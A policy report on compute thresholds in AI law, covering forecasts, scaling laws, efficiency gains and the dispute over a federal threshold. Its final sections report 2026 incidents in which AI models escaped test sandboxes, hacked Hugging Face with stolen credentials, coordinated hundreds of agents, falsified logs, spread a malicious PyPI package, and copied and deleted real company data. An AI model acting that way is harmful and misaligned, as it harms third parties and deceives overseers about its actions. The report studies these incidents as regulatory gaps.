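The number of models above a fixed threshold grows as compute gets cheaper and developers spend more. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast this growth to 2028. They first estimated how fast the total compute available for AI would grow. Historical data suggested that training compute grows by a factor of 6.3 a year, while a separate forecast gave a factor of 3.4 for AI compute as a whole. They weighted the lower figure three times as heavily as the higher one, for a central estimate of about 4.1.

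They then assumed that 40% of this compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years. They divided it among models using the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the year's largest took about 90% of training compute, and models 10 to 100 times smaller than the largest took most of the rest. Because the largest model's size was uncertain, they let that model take anywhere from 5% to 50% of the year's training compute. They ran a program 1,000 times that filled each tenfold size band with randomly sized models until the compute ran out. The table gives their median forecasts, with the range covering 90% of runs in brackets.

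| Year | Total above 10^25 FLOP at year's end | Total above 10^26 FLOP at year's end | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

Kumar and Manning tested the method on 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within its range. The test offers limited support because they had used the same years to set the method's parameters, and some of the ranges were wide. For 2023, the range for models above 10^23 FLOP was 36 to 128, and the actual number was 54. The database behind the forecast also includes only notable models, so the medians are probably too low. However, some models above 10^25 FLOP will never go on sale in Europe, and those do not concern the Commission.

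As of April 2025, Epoch AI had counted 30 models above 10^25 FLOP, including six released in the previous two months. At three a month, the total would have reached about 55 by the end of 2025 and would reach about 90 by the end of 2026. Both numbers are above Kumar and Manning's medians but within their ranges. Epoch AI's projection of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 is also within their forecast range.

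### Fixed and relative thresholds

A regulator who wants a steadier workload could define the threshold relative to the largest model. In Kumar and Manning's version, the regulator identifies the largest existing model at the start of each three-month period and covers any new model at least a tenth as large. The median forecast is that this would cover 14 to 16 new models a year. The fixed European threshold, by contrast, would cover nearly 50 new models in 2028, judging by the difference between the medians for 2027 and 2028.

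A relative threshold keeps the workload steadier, but it would no longer cover new models of 5 × 10^25 FLOP once the largest model was a hundred times bigger. If models of that size are dangerous this year, they will still be dangerous then, and more people will be able to afford to train them. A relative threshold also makes a developer's duties depend on what its competitors do, and most of them do not publish their training compute. A developer planning a six-month run could not be sure where the threshold would be when the run ended.

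Heim and Koessler expect regulators to find reasons to move a threshold in both directions. Improvements in algorithms are a reason to lower it. Regulators might raise it if models they had worried about turned out to be safe, if society's defences improved, or if it covered more small developers than they could manage. Weighing these reasons against each other can't be reduced to an automatic formula, so Heim and Koessler would let officials adjust even a relative threshold.

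Existing laws mix the two approaches. The EU's threshold is fixed at 10^25 FLOP, but its definition of high-impact capabilities refers to the most advanced models, which Heim and Koessler take to mean the most advanced at any given time. On that reading, the Commission should raise the threshold as the frontier moves. Until it does, providers of models just above the threshold should find the presumption easier to rebut. California's Department of Technology faces a similar tension in its annual review, because it must keep the definition at the frontier but also consider whether developers can tell before training whether the law will apply to them.

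### The dispute over a federal threshold

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a plan for federal legislation. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises OpenAI's June plan for describing pre-emption, the overriding of state laws, in far more detail than its threshold definitions. Anthropic's plan (2026) would apply to developers whose models require more than 10^25 FLOP and who also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover well-funded laboratories without revenue, to which California's heavier duties do not apply. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year and might later add a threshold based on capabilities, since the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall.

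Anthropic then turned its ideas into a draft bill and shared it with some congressional offices. Politico published the draft on 16 October, and David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, attacked its threshold the next day. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he accepted that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports a fuller version of the argument from 30 November. According to that version, the threshold is a hundred times too low because leading models use about 10^27 FLOP, and the largest laboratories could absorb the compliance costs more easily than their smaller rivals.

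Anthropic's main defence is the size test. Before Sacks's post, Cesar Fernandez, who handles the company's relations with state governments, told WIRED in an interview about state bills that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting" a $500 million revenue threshold. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, also answered critics of the draft in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino agreed that it was probably time to re-evaluate "risk thresholds", but he appears to have meant how large a disaster must be to count as catastrophic. He said the draft had taken its threshold from California law, and California's compute threshold is 10^26.

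Sacks is right that 10^25 FLOP is no longer the frontier. The largest run in Epoch AI's records used about fifty times as much. But a threshold of 10^27 would exclude every model in those records, and even 10^26 would exclude most of the Claude models released in 2026, according to Anthropic. The claim about startups holds only to the extent that the bill's size test is weak. Under the test in Anthropic's June plan, a startup could train above 10^25 FLOP and have no obligations until it had grown very large.

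The objection could grow stronger over time. Training with 10^25 FLOP cost only about $10 million at 2024 prices, and many established software companies may come to earn $500 million a year from AI. The compute test would then exclude few of them, so the law would in effect apply to any large company that trains its own models. The annual review in Anthropic's plan could correct this if the agency were willing to raise the threshold.

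Safety advocates criticized the same draft as too weak. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. Both bills would override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, so if the federal threshold were badly chosen, no state threshold would remain as a backup. Hashim also objects that the draft doesn't let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could make the rules stricter.

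### One model under each law

Suppose two companies each train a general-purpose model from scratch with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and offer it in Europe and the United States. At 2024 prices, the compute would cost each about $50 million. The small company has $40 million in revenue and spends $150 million a year on research. The large company earns $20 billion from AI.

| Rule | Small firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
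| EU AI Act | Must notify; systemic-risk duties unless it rebuts the presumption | The same |
| California SB 53 | No duties for this model | The same |
| New York RAISE Act | No duties for this model | The same |
| Illinois SB 315 | No duties for this model if the line is 10^26, as in the other two states | The same |
| 2023 executive order (revoked) | No report on the model | No report on the model, but a report on any sufficiently large computing cluster |
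| AI Diffusion Framework (rescinded) | No licence needed for the weights | The same |
| Anthropic's June plan | Exempt | Full duties |
| A 10^25 threshold with no size test | Full duties | Full duties |

With 16,000 H100s, the run would take about 90 days and pass Europe's threshold of 10^25 FLOP on day 18. The two-week notification period could start before training begins, because it runs from when each firm learns that its model will cross the threshold, and each firm knows this from its own plans. The small firm has a reasonable case for rebutting the presumption if its tests show that the model is well behind the best. The large firm could make the same argument, since the presumption concerns the model and not the company.

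A relative threshold would give an unstable answer. The largest run in Epoch AI's records used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which puts both models at about one-tenth of the maximum. If Sacks's figure of 10^27 is correct, they are already below one-tenth and outside the threshold.

Now suppose each firm improves its model with another 6 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning. This brings each model's total to 1.1 × 10^26, and California's law applies because it counts later training. The small firm must publish a transparency report when it releases the new version, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers. The large firm must do all of this and also have a published safety framework that covers the model, summarise its risk assessments and send the state its findings on internal use. If neither firm published anything, the attorney general could seek the $1 million penalty only from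 the large one.

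## How well training compute predicts what a model can do

Compute thresholds work only to the extent that training compute predicts capability. It does so fairly well for models of similar design and age, but much less well across different designs and years.

### Scaling laws and benchmark scores

The evidence for a link between training compute and capability starts with loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −log(probability) over the tokens that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between seven equally likely tokens, since e^2 ≈ 7.4. Researchers sometimes report e^loss, called the perplexity, instead of the loss.

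Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, whose 2020 paper also contains the 6ND rule for estimating compute, trained language models of many sizes and compared their losses. If the developer chooses the size of the model well, loss falls with training compute (C) along a smooth curve:

loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so a loss of 2 would fall to 1.78. Though small, this reduction was regular enough for developers to forecast the loss of a large training run from a series of smaller ones.

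How well a model performs for a given amount of training compute depends heavily on its size. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) compared two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion. By the 6ND rule, they used similar amounts of compute, 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP for Gopher and 5.9 × 10^23 for Chinchilla. But Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, more than seven percentage points higher than Gopher.

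Regulators care about abilities, which are harder to forecast than loss. *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (Owen, 2024) reports forecasts, based on smaller models, of the scores of models with ten times more compute. The forecasts were off by about 6 percentage points for the average over a set of difficult tasks, but the typical error for individual tasks was 18 points. This is a problem for regulators because they usually worry about one particular ability, such as finding software flaws, rather than the average.

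Developers also differ in how much capability they get from their compute. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) examined about 100 public models and found that capability rose regularly with compute within a model family, but some families converted compute into capability much more efficiently than others. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of forecasting how well models carry out tasks as agents, some based on compute and others on release date. Its main forecasts used release date, which, unlike a FLOP count, partly reflects the algorithms and data that developers had at the time.

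### How efficiency erodes a threshold

Better algorithms and better training data reduce the compute needed for a given result. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a scaling law to more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard text-prediction tests, allowing each FLOP to become more effective over time. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. They also found that growth in compute had improved performance more than better algorithms had.

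If the halving time is h months, a capability that takes C₀ FLOP today will take the following amount after t months:

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

If the requirement halves every h months, it falls tenfold in h × log₂10 months, or about 3.32h. For a halving time of eight months, that is about 27 months. The table also applies the formula to a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in February 2025, the month when the first model that Epoch AI placed above that level was released.

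| Halving time | Time for a tenfold fall | FLOP needed to match the model in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 17 months | 4.7 × 10^24 |
| 8 months | 27 months | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| 14 months | 47 months | 3.4 × 10^25 |

In all three cases, a developer could now build an equally capable model without reaching California's threshold of 10^26. At the fastest rate, training the model would also stay below the EU's threshold of 10^25.

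The data behind the eight-month figure, however, end in 2023, before the first models that reason step by step, and they measure text prediction rather than useful work. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addressed the second problem. It used results from models tested on several benchmarks to place all the benchmarks and models on a single scale, then estimated how efficiency had changed. Its estimates were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. Benchmarks can exaggerate such gains, because newer models may have been trained on the questions or tuned for the tests.

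*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost of running models instead. After removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, it estimated that algorithmic progress cut this cost about threefold a year, or by half every 7.6 months. The agreement with the earlier figure is encouraging, but a model that is cheaper to run is not always cheaper to train.

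Researchers also disagree on a more basic question, whether algorithmic progress has a single rate. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested important innovations from 2012 to 2023 on small models. Together, these innovations reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten, whereas earlier work implied a total reduction of about 22,000-fold. They then compared the transformer with the LSTM, the older design it replaced, at several scales and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. By extrapolating to larger models and adding estimates from other research, they could explain a 6,930-fold reduction, most of it from the change to transformers. They concluded that progress for small models had been much slower than people assumed.

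Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates scale dependence with invented numbers. A mixture-of-experts design might improve efficiency by a factor of only 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP, but by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their own progress every few months, so that scale changes little between measurements and distorts their figures only slightly. Scale dependence helps regulators in one way, because developers with very little compute gain less from each discovery than the averages suggest. But the gains may be largest at 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, where the legal thresholds are.

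Progress in pretraining may also have sped up in 2026. Pachocki published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models to support a proposal for shared limits based on that loss (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the data in a post for the evaluation organisation METR (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026), and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

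A developer can also reduce loss by using more compute, so this is not an estimate of efficiency. It may not even be a reliable sign of faster progress. OpenAI measured loss on a sample of its own code, and it admits the sample is small (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the sudden bend in the curve is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. METR found that scores on a broad index of capabilities had not accelerated to the same degree, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). There is good reason to suspect that the halving time for 2026 is shorter than eight months, but no public measurement establishes this.

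### Reinforcement learning

The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 describe pre-training, but since 2024 developers have obtained much of their models' improvement from reinforcement learning. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, OpenAI scaled up pre-training by another factor of ten for GPT-4.5 and then quietly retired the model. Meanwhile, reinforcement learning on existing models produced o1, o3 and GPT-5, which were much better at mathematics and programming.

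The table shows the difference, using figures from Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, as 机器之心 reports them. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer. The capability score is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The two companies' losses are not comparable.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
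|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's curve as showing that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. General progress sped up over the same period, with the best score on Epoch AI's index rising almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before (*AI capabilities progress has sped up*).

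A regulator who counted only pre-training compute would have paid more attention to GPT-4.5 than to o3, although o3 was more capable. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned early on that lawmakers in several jurisdictions were assuming more advanced AI would come from larger pre-training runs. The EU and California have since decided to count later training as well. This is an improvement, but it adds together compute from pre-training and later training, which have very different effects.

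Suppose a developer uses 10^25 FLOP to train a model with 100 billion active parameters (N). Pre-training takes 6N FLOP per token, so this is enough for about 17 trillion tokens, and the model gets a correction on every one. In reinforcement learning the model first has to write its attempt, which adds another 2N FLOP per token, and it may get only one score at the end. If each attempt is 10,000 tokens long, it takes 8 × 10^15 FLOP, so the same compute is enough for 1.25 billion scores. The model gets about 13,000 times fewer pieces of feedback, but each one reflects the result the developer wants, such as whether a program works. The total counted under the law is 10^25 FLOP in both cases. OpenAI has not published o3's total, so it is unclear whether o3 used more training compute overall than GPT-4.5.

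### Inference and specialised models

A user can also improve a finished model's results by giving it more compute for each task. The model can then reason for longer, or make many attempts so that the best answer can be kept. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^300). Repeated attempts help only if the user can recognise the right answer, which is often easy with a mathematical proof or an attack on a computer system.

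With a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B and 10,000 tokens per attempt, the 300 attempts take about 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP. One H100 could do that much computation in under two hours. Meta used about 16 million times as much to train Llama 3.1 405B.

A count of training compute leaves out inference compute, which a model uses when it runs. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU AI Act, the revoked US executive order and the UK's voluntary arrangements all attach no duties to inference compute. Ansari suggests that a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in one that samples repeatedly or reasons for longer. This hundredfold reduction is an illustration rather than a measurement, and the ratio surely differs between tasks.

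Such gains used to have a natural limit, since a model did best with about as much compute per task as it had used in training. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) argues that some recent models keep improving well beyond that, which makes dangerous capabilities much harder to test for. An evaluator with a modest budget may find a model harmless when a user who can spend more could get far more out of it. This weakens the evaluations on which Heim and Koessler would base safeguards.

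Specialised models fall below general thresholds because a narrow subject takes less training. Evo 2, a model of DNA from the Arc Institute, has 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. If each nucleotide counts as a token, the 6ND rule gives 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a quarter of the EU's threshold and about one forty-fifth of California's. But the model would have exceeded the 2023 executive order's separate threshold for biological models by a factor of 22. A low FLOP count is a poor guide to whether such a model could help someone design a pathogen, so regulators who care about that risk need a test specific to biology.

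### Anthropic's disclosure of 4 December 2026

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X on 4 December that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP, even including post-training, and that many had used considerably less, including some that pushed the frontier of capabilities. He and Kaplan, whose article came out the same day, were the first two names on the 2020 scaling-law paper. They did the most to establish that training compute is a good guide to capability, but both now say this is no longer true.

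McCandlish attributes this to better algorithms, saying that more efficient training lets a model reach a higher level with the same compute or less, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) also reports a prediction that progress may accelerate without much larger training runs, because AI systems are taking over more of the research on algorithms. According to 机器之心, Kaplan said a developer might be able to stay at the frontier indefinitely without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it placed no limit on the speed of its internal research.

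This comes close to refuting the case for a threshold of 10^26. California and New York chose that number to identify frontier models, but a developer can now advance the frontier with a model that is exempt from both laws' duties for frontier models. McCandlish said that relying on 10^26 alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, outside regulation. Anthropic called the figure a starting point when it supported California's bill, and since June it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. Erben and colleagues had advised the European Commission to raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, as Ansari notes in the paper on hardware. That change would now exempt most of the year's Claude models from the presumption of systemic risk.

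The disclosure also casts doubt on outside estimates of training compute. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware, had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, but lowered his guess in a reply to backslashN. If analysts have also overestimated other companies' training compute, there may be fewer models above 10^26 FLOP than the forecasts imply.

McCandlish said "most" models, named none and gave no individual figures. Nesov points out that the statement is compatible with more than 10^26 FLOP for Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models, and probably for Opus 5.5. The California threshold may therefore still cover the best current model, though perhaps not for long. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods developed since then are about three times as efficient. If both guesses are right, a developer could now match Fable 5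 with about 10^26 FLOP.

Other companies may also need more compute for the same result. Anthropic does not know its competitors' figures, but McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than they do, and accepts that a lower threshold might affect it more than most companies. Publishing the information hurt Anthropic competitively, but the information supports the threshold the company is lobbying for. California's law gives officials no way to check the information.

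Small developers are still at a disadvantage at the frontier. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic had the equivalent of 1.2 million H100s at the end of 2025. At the efficiency Meta achieved with Llama, these could perform 10^26 FLOP in about two and a half days, so the final training run is a small part of what the company computes in a year. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A developer with 16,000 H100s could complete the same final run in about six months, but it would have had far less compute for discovering the methods that made the run worthwhile. The compute available to a whole company may therefore now be a better sign of its capabilities than the compute used to train any one model. McCandlish suggests that regulators should also look at what models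 can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

### Hooker's critique and the case for a crude filter

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, predicted much of this in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She called existing thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail, because the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Lawmakers who write a number into law assume they can predict which abilities will appear at which scale, but researchers have a poor record of predicting this. Hooker also objected that developers can improve a model after pre-training, or at inference, with very little compute.

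Part of Hooker's evidence is that small models often beat much larger ones. Llama 3 8B, released in 2024, outperformed Falcon 180B from the year before with about 4% of the parameters. The gap in compute is smaller because Meta trained Llama on far more text, 15 trillion tokens compared with Falcon's 3.5 trillion. The 6ND rule gives 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon. Llama still used only about a fifth of the compute, which supports Hooker's point, but comparing only parameter counts makes compute look like a worse predictor than it is.

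Hooker would keep thresholds but have them move with the models being released, and she recommends an index of risk that combines compute with other measures. Heim and Koessler also call compute a crude measure, and want it only as a first filter. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), by the expert group that advised California's governor, similarly describes thresholds as "often imperfect but necessary tools". It recommended that policymakers be able to replace the metric itself as well as change the number. Ansari accepts training compute as a useful way to identify models for closer examination, but not as a complete system of regulation.

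The reply to Hooker is strong on timing, because a developer can estimate compute before there is any model to test. It is also acceptable for a filter to catch some harmless models. In Europe, the provider of such a model has to submit a notification and a rebuttal, which is a small burden for a company that can pay for a run of 10^25 FLOP.

Missing a dangerous model is more serious. The European Commission can still designate a model that its threshold misses, but California has no such power, so the threshold alone decides for models under 10^26 FLOP. Hooker's criticism therefore applies more strongly to California's law than to Europe's. Lowering California's threshold to 10^25 would help for a while, but if efficiency keeps improving at its historical rate, the capabilities now found just above 10^25 could be reached with less compute than that within a few months.

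### Old capabilities spread while new ones appear at the top

Greater efficiency helps small and large developers in different ways. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes an access effect, in which more developers can afford a given capability as it gets cheaper, from a performance effect, in which each developer can do more with the compute it already has. If one company has a thousand times more compute than another and both become ten times as efficient, the first still has a thousand times more and will usually reach new capabilities first. Algorithms whose efficiency gains grow with scale would widen its lead.

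The access effect is faster when measured in money than in FLOP because hardware also improves. Suppose the compute needed for a capability halves every eight months and the price of compute halves every two years. The rates add up (1/8 + 1/24 = 1/6 halvings per month), so the cost of the capability halves every six months and falls tenfold in about 20 months. A capability that took a 10^26 FLOP run in 2024, and cost $104 million at Clark's price, would cost about $10 million 20 months later and $1 million after 40 months, provided that the methods behind the savings became public.

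The same assumptions give a rough estimate of how long the leaders stay ahead. An eight-month halving time makes compute 2.8 times as effective each year. A developer whose compute stayed at 1% of the amount used to train today's leading model would need about 53 months to match that model. If its compute instead grew fivefold each year, in line with the trend for leading models, it would need about 21 months. Sharing of methods and distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, could shorten both periods, while trade secrets and scale dependence could lengthen them. During that time, governments can observe a new danger at a few large companies and prepare for it, for example by having software flaws repaired, before many others can build a model that poses it.

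## Why compute rules can fail with developers who mean to comply

A compute threshold can correctly identify a developer who wants to obey the law and still not make that developer's models safer, for any of four reasons. A model may fall below the threshold. Harm may happen during internal testing, before the duties that come with release apply. The law may require a safeguard that nobody yet knows how to build or test. Competition may push a careful company to do only what the law also requires of its rivals.

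Leading models already fell below California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in 2025. Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick, whom Willison quotes, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that the law would also not cover DeepSeek's latest models, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer whose models all fall below the threshold can comply without doing anything. The other three problems also affect developers well above the threshold, several of which had serious accidents in 2026.

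### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. To measure their full ability, it switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. It ran the models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only outside connection was an internal service for fetching software packages. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, might have the test answers, and they broke into its systems using stolen credentials and other methods.

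Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing whose models were responsible. It announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own models five days later. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The research groups METR and Redwood Research later investigated with OpenAI's permission. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents (copies of the models working on the test) had found a shared message board, and that 700 of them joined the attack. Agents also falsified parts of their activity logs.

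The investigation covered only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company responded. The public therefore knows much more about what the models did than about whether OpenAI could have stopped them sooner.

### Why California's reporting duty did not apply

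SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He was evidently referring to the definition of a critical safety incident, not to the compute threshold. The office later told Pho that the law was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

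*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines that definition, which New York and Illinois also use. Three of its four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to a catastrophe as the law defines it. The fourth requires no injury or damage, but it applies only if a frontier model uses deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and does so in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

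KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and their reading is closer to the statute's words, because OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking in a closed environment, not deception of OpenAI. In July they were unsure whether the models had deceived anyone, since nobody had publicly reported whether the agents had hidden their actions. The falsified logs have since made deception easier to show. The remaining obstacle is showing catastrophic risk, because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was small. The argument that OpenAI had a duty to report is therefore stronger now than when Snow spoke, but still uncertain.

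Sam McCandlish of Anthropic has blamed reliance on the 10^26 threshold for leaving the incident unregulated. California's explanation does not support this. A threshold of 10^25 would have covered more developers without changing the definition of an incident, so on the state's reading the hack would still not have been reportable. The compute threshold could be a second cause only if the models were below 10^26, since the fourth category covers only frontier models. Outsiders cannot rule that out without OpenAI's figures, but the Emergency Services office did not rely on it, and the Carnegie Endowment listed OpenAI among the companies that analysts believed had crossed the threshold by October 2025. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the governor's announcement of the state's November report on its AI laws, assigns no blame but calls for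 both wider incident reporting and standards that cover all developers. On the available evidence, the definition of harm was enough to exclude the incident, and nobody has shown that the compute threshold contributed.

Lawmakers can easily repeat the mistake. Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress on 23 July and cited the Hugging Face breach as an example of the danger. The bill would require large developers to be able to suspend or shut down their most powerful models on government orders. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill's reporting duty applies only outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face breach would therefore probably not have been reportable.

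### What OpenAI and Senator Wiener asked for

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. OpenAI wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers would have to monitor these models for behavior that could get past a third party's security and expose its confidential information, and they would need stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

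These changes would cover a repeat of the Hugging Face attack, but perhaps not a breakout that did less damage. The day before it admitted responsibility for that attack, OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. If the model did not break into anything or expose anyone's secrets, OpenAI's wording would not cover the escape, although it might be the kind of early warning a regulator needs.

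Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that the law was still strong but the work was not finished. By September he was arguing that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. That bill would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024, saying its focus on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. On 3 September Wiener joined other lawmakers in calling for frontier companies to slow development, though he did not call for a complete pause.

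Wiener was running for Congress at the time and had an interest in defending his first bill. An audit might not have found the unknown flaw in OpenAI's package service. But a mandatory auditor could have asked what the company did about the warning signs in May, which the voluntary investigators had agreed not to examine.

### Anthropic's testing incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had also broken into real systems during tests. It disclosed three incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September, it disclosed a fourth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* and examined why the models had behaved this way.

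All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. Each model had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software, and used credentials leaked by a computer that installed it to enter a security company's database |
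| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records |
| Internal research model | Broke into third-party accounts, then stopped when it recognised that they were real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task |

A regulator who knew the exact training compute of all four models would not have learned about the open connection from those figures. Given McCandlish's disclosure, some of the models may not have counted as frontier models in California. Anthropic tested its models before release, with outside help, and published its findings about their behaviour, so it is hard to describe these as accidents at a company with no safety procedures.

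Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the partner's environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. Isolation is an ordinary engineering safeguard, and a law could require developers and their contractors to have someone check it. Anthropic first treated the incidents mainly as operational failures of this kind, but later concluded that the models' own behaviour had been part of the problem.

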